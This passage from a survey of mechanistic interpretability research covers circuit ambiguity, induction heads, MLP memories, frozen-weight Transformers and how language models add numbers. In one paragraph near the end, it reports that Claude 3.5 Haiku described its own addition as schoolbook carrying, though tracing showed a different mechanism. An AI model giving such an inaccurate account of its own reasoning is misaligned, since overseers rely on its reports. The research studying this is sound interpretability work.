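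One strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for activations that match its variables. Testing only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match variables to activations with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including matches for both algorithms.

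The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity.

XOR has only four noise-free inputs, so even a perfect score constrains the interpretation very little, whereas modular addition has thousands of inputs and its formulas make precise predictions about numerical scores. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scale needs to show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

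Another source of ambiguity is how researchers match activations to an algorithm's variables. A variable may be spread over many units, so researchers usually allow a linear map from the activations to the variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm that gives the same answers. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so the map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. The other is that for each possible output, some activations produce it, so after a swap the map can select activations that give the output the algorithm predicts.

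Sutter and colleagues demonstrated the problem on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is Mary. With a flexible enough map, the untrained models matched the proposed algorithm with 100% IIA.

Linear maps avoid this result, but they can miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers have found such encodings in small recurrent networks, but reports no known case of a causal variable encoded this way in a pretrained large language model. This is some evidence for using only linear maps, though researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find exceptions.

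### Stricter tests and comparisons between networks

One response is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if researchers state their purpose. It works less well for predicting behaviour on untested inputs, where two successful explanations may give different predictions.

More demanding interventions can rule out some candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network with two parallel pathways, each able to produce the answer alone. A circuit containing either pathway passes the usual test. If the network relied only on the first pathway, it would fail when that pathway was disabled, but the second takes over. In this case, adding interventions on single components leaves only one explanation.

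Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend a fuller version of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for every state of the network and justify leaving out any component. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because an explanation with one extra unit could be correct. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that reproducing a behaviour shows only that a circuit is one of those that could do so. A stronger claim needs evidence against the alternatives.

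Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to identify it, which is an easier problem. They create variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then measure how well a linear map can translate the activations of one network into those of another. They count two networks as equivalent if, by this measure, a network's own variants are no more similar to it than the other network is.

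To calibrate the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They compiled the programs into Transformers and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same program had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the method also detected similarity between different programs that take the same general approach.

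This calibration is stronger than most evidence about interpretability methods, because the researchers knew the right answers in advance. With ordinary trained networks, however, researchers must find a circuit before they can make the variants, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that other circuits might pass the same tests. The comparison also uses linear maps, so it relies on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues question.

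### Algorithms that agree only on the training lengths

The clock and pizza networks correctly add all 3,481 possible pairs of numbers modulo 59. They work in different ways but compute the same function, since they give the same answer to every possible input. By contrast, sequences of shuffles or brackets can be any length, so networks that agree on all the training sequences may still compute different functions.

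Li and colleagues' models were almost perfect up to about the training length, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Models with the associative algorithm generally kept working on longer sequences than those with the parity-associative one. Their failures also fitted the algorithms. Associative models lost accuracy on the arrangement and on its parity at the same length, while parity-associative models could still give the parity at lengths where they could no longer give the arrangement. In this case, finding out how a model works also helps to identify which of several functions the training favoured.

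Researchers who know the algorithm can also tell when a network learns it. Nanda and colleagues' network fitted its training sums early but did badly on new ones until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on those rose suddenly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. They measured how well the five key frequencies worked on their own and found that the rotation algorithm had been developing gradually since about epoch 1,400. The sudden improvement came while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was removing the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their networks never generalised.

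For the bracket task, Wen and colleagues trained networks on strings of fewer than 28 brackets and tested them on strings of 400 to 500. Networks whose matched pairs cancelled less completely tended to do worse. The researchers then added a training penalty for networks whose predictions changed when extra matched pairs appeared at the start of a string. This improved both cancellation and accuracy on the long strings.

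## Freezing and removing parts to separate attention from MLP layers

Transformers are often described as using attention to move information between positions and MLP layers to store and transform it. The architecture guarantees part of this, since only attention connects positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a network with only an input embedding and an output matrix. Such a network can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, and adding MLP layers wouldn't let it use any earlier token.

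The rest of the summary is an empirical claim. Attention also has weight matrices, which transform the vectors it moves and could store facts too. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical Transformer's parameters, so they have more room for storage, but that doesn't prove that training puts the facts there.

### Two circuits in each attention head

Elhage and colleagues rewrite an attention head as two separate matrix products. Leaving out layer normalisation and the scaling of the scores,

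$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ belongs to the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ belongs to the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream from the positions it attends to. Researchers can study the two separately. If they record the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ from one run and hold them fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input.

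In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers, the head's input consists only of embeddings. Both circuits then become tables with a row and a column for every token:

$$E^\top W_Q^\top W_K E \qquad\text{and}\qquad U W_O W_V E$$

Here $E$ has one column per token and $U$ is the output matrix. The QK table shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, and the OV table shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, which makes it hard to summarise. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to do a lot of copying, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next.

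### How an induction head works

With two layers, attention can copy more selectively. For example, given the text "red fox saw red", an induction head predicts "fox" because "fox" followed "red" last time.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | fox | saw | red |
| Added by the layer-1 head | – | previous was "red" | previous was "fox" | previous was "saw" |
| Match with the layer-2 query "red" | no | yes | no | no |

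The layer-1 head attends from each position to the one before it and adds the earlier token's identity to the residual stream, in directions that don't overwrite the current token. The layer-2 head computes its keys from this added information but its query from the current token. At position 4 the query is "red", which matches the key at position 2. If the match has a score of 5 and the other positions score 0, softmax gives position 2 a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or 98%. The OV circuit then copies that position's token, "fox", into the prediction.

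A single attention layer can't do this in the same way, because its key at position 2 would depend only on "fox" and the position, not on the "red" before it.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token, and the heads still attended to the right places. The weights also fitted the account, since in every induction head the QK circuit favoured matching tokens and the OV circuit favoured copying. One layer-1 head supplied the previous token to several induction heads. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes a similar arrangement in a model with four heads per layer, where one head did most of the previous-token step and several heads shared the induction step.

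Elhage and colleagues' small models had no MLP layers, and they acknowledge that they had much less success in understanding those.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that MLP layers are memories is older than most of the experiments that test it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues pointed out the mathematical similarity in 2019, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) looked for the memories in a trained model in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Without its bias terms, an MLP layer is a sum over its hidden units:

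$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\, k_i \cdot x)\; v_i$$

The "key" $k_i$ is a row of the layer's first matrix, and the "value" $v_i$ is a column of its second. When the input vector matches a key, the layer adds the corresponding value to the residual stream in proportion to the match.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 hidden units per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer and found the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and these patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in upper layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows.

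The evidence about the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output matrix to get a prediction, and checked whether it matched the next word in the key's top passage. The match rate was close to zero in the first ten layers and rose to 3.5% in the upper ones. That is far above the 0.0004% expected from guessing, but it leaves most values unexplained. The results also suggest that a layer rarely works by looking up one entry. Between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from that of every single unit.

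A key that responds to a topic also depends on attention, which must first bring in information from earlier words. Researchers still use the key-value view. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it to analyse which concepts the values represent.

### Removing an MLP layer and training without one

Patterns in a layer's activations don't show what would happen without the layer. Two kinds of experiment test this, and they measure different things. Suppose ordinary training ends with attention weights $\hat a$ and MLP weights $\hat m$. An ablation removes the MLP layers from the trained network and tests $(\hat a, 0)$. A freezing experiment holds the MLP weights at their random starting values $m_0$, trains the attention weights to new values $\tilde a$, and tests $(\tilde a, m_0)$.

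Ablation therefore shows which parts a trained network uses, while freezing shows whether a network can learn the task without training a given part. Removing a part may break a trained network even if the network could have learned the task with that part frozen from the start.

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) try to separate two kinds of prediction. After "John gave a book to", a model can predict "the" from the word "to" alone, which is a distributional association. To predict "Mary", it has to find her name earlier in the text, which is in-context reasoning.

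Their artificial task has the same structure. Each sequence has a target character, which appears after a fixed trigger character. Half the time, a noise token that is the same in every sequence appears after the trigger instead. The target changes from one sequence to the next, so the network has to find it in the context.

A two-layer Transformer learned to predict the noise token about half the time, matching its frequency in the data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second layer's MLP, the network predicted the target with probability about 0.98. Its second-layer attention went to targets that had followed the trigger, and not to noise tokens. The trained network therefore stored the generic association between trigger and noise in the MLP and used attention to look up the target.

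They then trained a model with no MLP layers. It also learned the generic association, but stored it in the value matrix of its attention layer. The ablation had correctly located the association in the first network, but an MLP wasn't necessary for storing it.

Chen and colleagues argue that training tends to store the noise association in the MLP because the MLP learns it faster than attention does. They analyse one gradient step in a simplified network whose weights all start at zero. The MLP receives the trigger directly, so the number of examples it needs to learn that noise follows the trigger hardly depends on the vocabulary size $N$. The attention layer at first averages over the whole context, which makes the signal $N$ times weaker, so it needs on the order of $N$ examples. The analysis covers only the start of training, but it fits the experiment, in which the network learned the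 noise token well before the target.

Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in the Pythia model with one billion parameters. Given "Madrid is located in", the model predicted "the" with probability 0.499 and "Spain" with probability 0.079. After they replaced some MLP weights with a low-rank approximation, the probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300. They count "Spain" as reasoning because it combines the subject and the relation in the prompt. But "Spain" isn't in the prompt, so the answer must come from the weights. This result separates generic predictions from specific ones, which isn't quite the same as separating stored knowledge from information in the context.

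### Which tasks survive frozen attention

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained a standard Transformer and three restricted versions. Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values, and Frozen-MLP does the same with the MLP weights. MixiT replaces the attention weights themselves with a fixed random matrix, so each position mixes the others in the same proportions whatever the tokens are.

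| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value by its key | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeated induction steps | 99.99% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets | 95.8% | – | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | – | 90.9% | 92.6% |
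| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |

MixiT did well on arithmetic, brackets and sentiment, and badly on retrieval. In the arithmetic tasks, each digit or number always occupies the same place, so a network doesn't have to work out where to attend. Counting brackets needs an average over the whole string, and Dong and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends mostly on the words taken together. In retrieval, however, the relevant position changes with the query. Dong and colleagues propose using MixiT to test whether a task requires attention that depends on the input.

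The success of Frozen-QK is more surprising, because it formed induction heads without training its query and key matrices. Its attention scores can still change during training, so "random attention" is a misleading name. The score is $x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j$, and freezing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ leaves $x_i$ and $x_j$ free to change. Training can adjust the embeddings, the value matrices and the MLP layers until the frozen matrices give useful scores. Dong and colleagues also prove that one layer of this kind, with an MLP, can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded domain.

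They argue that MixiT fails because its mixing step is linear in the input, so it cannot represent induction. This is less convincing, because the MLP after that step is nonlinear. There are finitely many token sequences of any fixed length, and a random mixture will almost always give each one a different vector, so a large enough MLP could act as a lookup table that maps every vector to the right answer. That table would be enormous, and MixiT's retrieval accuracy did fall quickly as the number of pairs grew, as one would expect if size were the obstacle.

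In the memorisation task, the network had to learn 262,144 random associations. Freezing the MLP layers reduced performance the most, and Dong and colleagues conclude that these layers are largely responsible for memorisation. But freezing them also fixed about 395,500 of the network's 790,400 weights, compared with about 66,000 for the queries and keys. To correct for this, they count the bits stored per trainable parameter, which gives 1.13 for Frozen-MLP, 2.25 for Frozen-QK and 2.98 for the standard network. The last figure may be too low, since the standard network had memorised all the associations.

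### Transformers with random inner layers

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze every attention and MLP layer at its random starting weights and trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the output matrix.

A two-layer Transformer of width 1,024 with random inner layers reached 100% accuracy on modular addition, ten-digit addition, balanced brackets and retrieval of a value by its marker. A fully trained LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached only 53% on ten-digit addition. Some of the Transformer's attention patterns resembled induction heads. For modular addition, its embeddings formed circles, as in fully trained networks that add by rotation.

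Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present before training and need only a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs. But in modular addition, the learned encoding supplies a substantial part of the algorithm by arranging 199 numbers on circles. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output matrix, accuracy on new sums was 0.4%. Balanced brackets are better evidence for their conclusion, because that task has only four tokens to embed.

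Training the inner layers makes a network much more efficient. At width 16, a fully trained network got 97.2% of modular sums right, while one with random inner layers got 1.3%. On simple children's stories, a random network of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32, but used roughly 14 times as many trained parameters. The random network's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

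Zhong and Andreas attribute the difference to subspace selection, in which trained embeddings steer the computation into a few directions of the residual stream where the random layers already do something useful. To test this, they trained random networks to imitate small target networks, and the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 and then 32. Dong and colleagues later found that adding layers can also reduce accuracy. On ten-digit addition, the random network's accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight, because the vectors at different positions became increasingly similar.

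A prompt can partly replace the encoding. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a Transformer whose weights are all random, including its embeddings, reproduce a kernel estimator, which is a weighted average of known outputs where the examples most similar to the query count most.

### Facts stored in attention weights

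If MLP layers were the only place for facts, an attention-only network would be a poor memory. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove otherwise in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. They start with a single matrix that stores $N$ associations $x \mapsto f(x)$. Give each input a random unit vector $e_x$ and each output a random unit vector $u_y$, both with $d$ entries, and let

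$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

To recall an association, multiply $W$ by $e_x$ and choose the output with the highest score:

$$u_y^\top W e_x = \sum_{x'} \big(u_y \cdot u_{f(x')}\big)\big(e_{x'} \cdot e_x\big)$$

For the correct answer, the term with $x' = x$ equals 1. Each other term is typically a product of two dot products, each around $1/\sqrt d$ in size, with random signs. Their sum is roughly $\sqrt N / d$, which is small when $N$ is well below $d^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and 10,000 associations, this interference is about 0.1. The matrix has $d^2$ weights, so its capacity grows almost in proportion to its number of parameters, provided no two inputs share an output. If all the input vectors were perpendicular, it could store only $d$ associations. An MLP layer with $m$ hidden units can store about $md$, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

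Nichani and colleagues then build one-layer Transformers that recall facts. The prompt contains a subject, such as "France", and a relation, such as "capital", among irrelevant tokens. Attention has to pick out these two words in either design, but the facts can be in different places:

- In the attention-only design, the value and output matrices map "France" to every answer connected with France and "capital" to every capital. Paris is the only answer to receive both contributions, so it has the highest score.
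- In the design with an MLP, attention adds the embeddings of "France" and "capital", and the MLP maps the sum to "Paris".

Either design needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts, and a lower bound shows that no method can do much better. In experiments, the number of facts that trained networks could store grew linearly with their total parameter count, across many ratios of attention to MLP weights. With 1,024 facts, Nichani and colleagues kept accuracy near 100% while shrinking the MLP and enlarging the attention layer. The network still needed attention to find the subject and the relation.

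The MLP layers may have mattered most in Dong and colleagues' memorisation experiment because they had more weights to train. Zhong and Andreas used the same task, and their network with random inner layers memorised about 107,000 bits. Frozen-MLP had about 132,000 more trained weights, presumably in attention, and stored about 340,000 more bits, or roughly 2.6 bits per extra weight. That is not far below the standard network's average. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different architectures, but it gives no reason to think that attention weights store much less than MLP weights.

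Other work also finds that attention can memorise. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) proves that the number of examples a single attention layer can memorise grows at least in proportion to its number of heads, with different heads memorising different sets of examples. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) compares models with equal parameter counts and finds that accuracy grows linearly with size in the attention-only model but not in the one with an MLP.

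Nichani and colleagues' analysis of training is also relevant to why networks learn generic associations first. When there are many more subjects than relations, their simplified attention-only model first learns to use the relation and ignore the subject. It then answers a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. Chen and colleagues saw a generic answer come first in a network that had an MLP to store it. Nichani and colleagues' model had no MLP, so this order doesn't depend on having one.

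### Several functions in one head

An attention head can have more than one function. In Nichani and colleagues' attention-only design, each head handles a group of subjects and relations, with their answers superimposed in the same matrix. Elhage and colleagues found that sharing a head can cause errors. Suppose one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "mind" and "bay" more likely when "keep" is attended to. The OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word attends to "keep", so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

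Removing such a head would remove all its functions, and a researcher who tested only one of them could easily mistake it for the head's whole purpose. Sometimes one function can be removed without the others, as in Chen and colleagues' model without MLP layers. That model's value matrix held both the generic association, which was the noise, and the mapping needed to copy the target, but in different subspaces. The noise lay in the directions with the smallest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs), and deleting those directions left the copying intact. For a simplified version with two possible targets and between 20% and 40% noise, Chen and colleagues prove that the trimmed matrix's probability of predicting noise tends to zero as training continues, while the full matrix keeps predicting noise as often as it occurs in the data.

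## Evidence from pretrained language models

Researchers who train a small network on one task know the function it is supposed to learn, and they can train it again with one thing changed. They have neither advantage with a pretrained language model. Its training text contains many sums, but nobody specified what the model should compute when given two numbers and an equals sign, and repeating the training on different text usually costs too much. The same weights are also used for a great many other tasks.

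One way around this is to study a narrow task with a known right answer. Addition is convenient because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so a researcher can test a model on all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three openly available models this way. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The function GPT-J computes therefore differs from addition on almost 2,000 problems. Most of the experiments below use only problems that the model answers correctly, so they explain its successes better than its errors.

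### Addition as a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models. They swapped the activations of one component at a time between prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from a number or the operator to the last position. The MLP layers affected the answer more than the attention heads did. In Llama3-8B, a probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

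To see what these MLP layers do, Nikankin and colleagues used the key-value view, in which each hidden unit, or neuron, responds to a pattern and promotes certain outputs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promoted the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties of a single number, such as whether it was even.

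Several rules of this kind can together determine an answer that no single rule does. For 226 − 68, a rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A second rule, for results that end in 8, reduces these to 158, 168 and 178, and a narrower range would leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, although a match required only enough overlap between the prompts that activate the neuron most strongly and those the rule predicts.

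They then disabled the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that type's rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because other rules also promoted the right answer.

The heuristics account less well for the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues found more relevant neurons for problems that Llama3-8B got wrong than for those it got right, although they had expected fewer. In total, the neurons promoted the correct answer only slightly less strongly on the problems it got wrong.

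### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that language models add with the clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in a small Transformer. They model the vector for a number $a$ as a combination of one straight line and four circles:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]_{T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark fit the matrix $C$ to the model's activations. With one circle, the formula describes a helix, and they also call the version with four circles a helix.

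To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, where they lie at 216° and 324°, the model can add their angles. The sum is 540°, equivalent to 180°, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, they lie at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. The number 195 has the same position on this circle, but the straight line separates it from 95.

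To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a prompt with the wrong first number and inserted a vector for the right one. The model's actual vector raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34, the fitted helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come merely from the formula's flexibility.

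In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, and later MLP layers convert that helix into an answer.

The evidence is weakest for the rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the trigonometric identities for sums of angles, but they could not isolate this computation. A helix for $a+b$ could also come from another method, such as a memorised table of digit sums. In small networks, researchers could distinguish the clock and pizza algorithms by how the scores depended on $a-b$, but pretrained language models have no comparable test. The experiments are therefore better evidence for how these models represent numbers than for how they add them.

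### Tracing a sum through sparse features

Single neurons are awkward units for this work because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer with a wider layer in which few units are active at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version whose units, called features, can contribute to several layers. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of the original MLP, then

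$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training makes $\hat y^\ell$ close to $y^\ell$ and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token.

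Ameisen and colleagues use these features to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model reaches its answer to one prompt:

1. They run the original model and hold its attention weights and normalisation factors fixed.
2. They replace each MLP output with the transcoder's approximation, and add back whatever the approximation missed as an "error node".
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later one. With attention and normalisation fixed, these contributions simply add up.
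4. They remove the parts with little influence on the answer and group similar features by hand.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One works with approximate sizes, where features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other works with last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to one for sums ending in 5. The paths combine to give 95.

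The digit path needs the intermediate "lookup" feature for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, plus a constant. Call this input $g(x,y)$. Then

$$g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to exceed its threshold on both pairs on the left, but it would then also exceed it on at least one pair on the right, where the sums are 4 and 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that detects particular combinations.

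Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of selected features in the original model. Reversing the features for a final 6 made the model output 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Reversing those for a final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a final 2. The results support separate paths for size and last digit, but the model doesn't follow the simplified diagram exactly.

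The lookup feature also works outside sums. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found it active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, however, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1 instead of the lookup. They suggest that the model learned to give this description from people's explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

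### Whether the three accounts conflict

| | Heuristics | Rotation | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues |
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer model |
| Unit of description | Single MLP neurons | Directions in the residual stream | Transcoder features |
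| How two numbers give a sum | Many neurons promote numbers that fit their rules | The model adds angles on several circles | Lookup features combine digits and approximate sizes |

Much of the disagreement between the first two accounts comes from describing the computation at different levels. A neuron that responds whenever $a+b$ ends in 5 follows a simple rule, but its activity also repeats with period 10, so a cosine can describe it. Different models can't explain the disagreement, since both accounts cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Ameisen and colleagues found that some of their features resembled Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons, and they regard the two approaches as complementary.

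The accounts still differ over whether one procedure handles all sums. Rotation treats every pair of numbers alike, but all three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models did worse on larger numbers. Noise in the number vectors might explain that, but not the features Ameisen and colleagues found for numbers beginning with particular digits, such as 950 to 959, which the few circles cannot describe. The evidence favours a mixture of rules that share a partly circular representation of numbers.

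This may not hold for every language model. The open models in these studies read each of the numbers as a single token, while others, such as Gemma-2-9B, split numbers into digits and need extra steps to combine them.

### Parallel paths

Addition illustrates a problem that Dutta raises in his DESY abstract, the existence of several parallel computation paths. He also lists the lack of robustness of replacement models based on autoencoders and the question of how to formalise "causal models embedded in training". He promises an alternative view of Transformer functions that could address these problems, but doesn't describe it in the abstract.

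Parallel paths occur in factual recall as well as arithmetic. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". They also found a second path to "Austin" that doesn't go through Texas.

Such redundancy makes it hard to find a circuit by removing components. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of GPT-2 that complete facts such as "The official language of France is". They went through the connections between attention heads and MLP layers and discarded those whose removal hardly lowered the probability of the right answer. When two paths are redundant, this procedure can discard one and keep the other.

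In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits kept less than 10% of the connections and over 70% of the performance, measured by how often the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens. Random circuits of the same size scored zero. On new facts, some circuits did better than the whole model. For the countries of famous landmarks, the circuit scored 36% and the whole model 16%. Yao and colleagues suggest that components outside the circuit had been adding noise. Those components are part of what the model computes, so a circuit that leaves them out doesn't fully explain the model, even if it answers correctly.

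Attribution graphs handle parallel paths better because they divide up a single run without removing anything. They can show both the Texas path and the shortcut, but only if the replacement model computes the answer the same way as the original.

### Where replacement models break down

An attribution graph always reproduces the original output because its error nodes make up the difference, so this agreement is no evidence that the features are right. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best transcoder for an 18-layer model without error nodes, and with attention running normally, on prompts that the original model completed correctly but not very confidently. It gave the same most likely token as the original on half of them. Reconstruction errors averaged about 11.5% in that model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

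The errors are worse on unusual inputs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, the part of the graph covering the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Attribution graphs also leave out how the attention weights are computed, because they hold those weights fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", an induction head can predict "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not why the head attended to it. Elhage and colleagues' older analysis of small attention-only models could explain that step.

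Even an accurate transcoder may compute the right output differently from the original network. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy network with a known Boolean circuit, where the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same result. The penalty on active features encourages this. If the original network computes $A \to B \to C$, a feature for $A$ that can write directly to later layers may reproduce the effect of $B$ without a separate feature for $B$. The post also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

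Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and test their graphs by changing features in both the original model and the replacement. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers. They also test individual graphs fairly leniently, usually changing whole groups of features, keeping attention fixed, and choosing the range of layers with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes.

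These results support Dutta's complaint about robustness. The strongest evidence from attribution graphs comes from changes to the original model's output, such as "Sacramento" replacing "Austin", because that output doesn't depend on whether the transcoder captures all of the model's computation.

### Common answers and rare answers

Researchers usually can't study data bias in a pretrained model by changing the training text and training again, but they can predict how the text should affect the model and look for that effect. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) predicted that a model's accuracy would depend on how common the correct answer is, and this effect appeared in GPT-4's letter counting. The paper also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks and, to a lesser degree, on improbable inputs.

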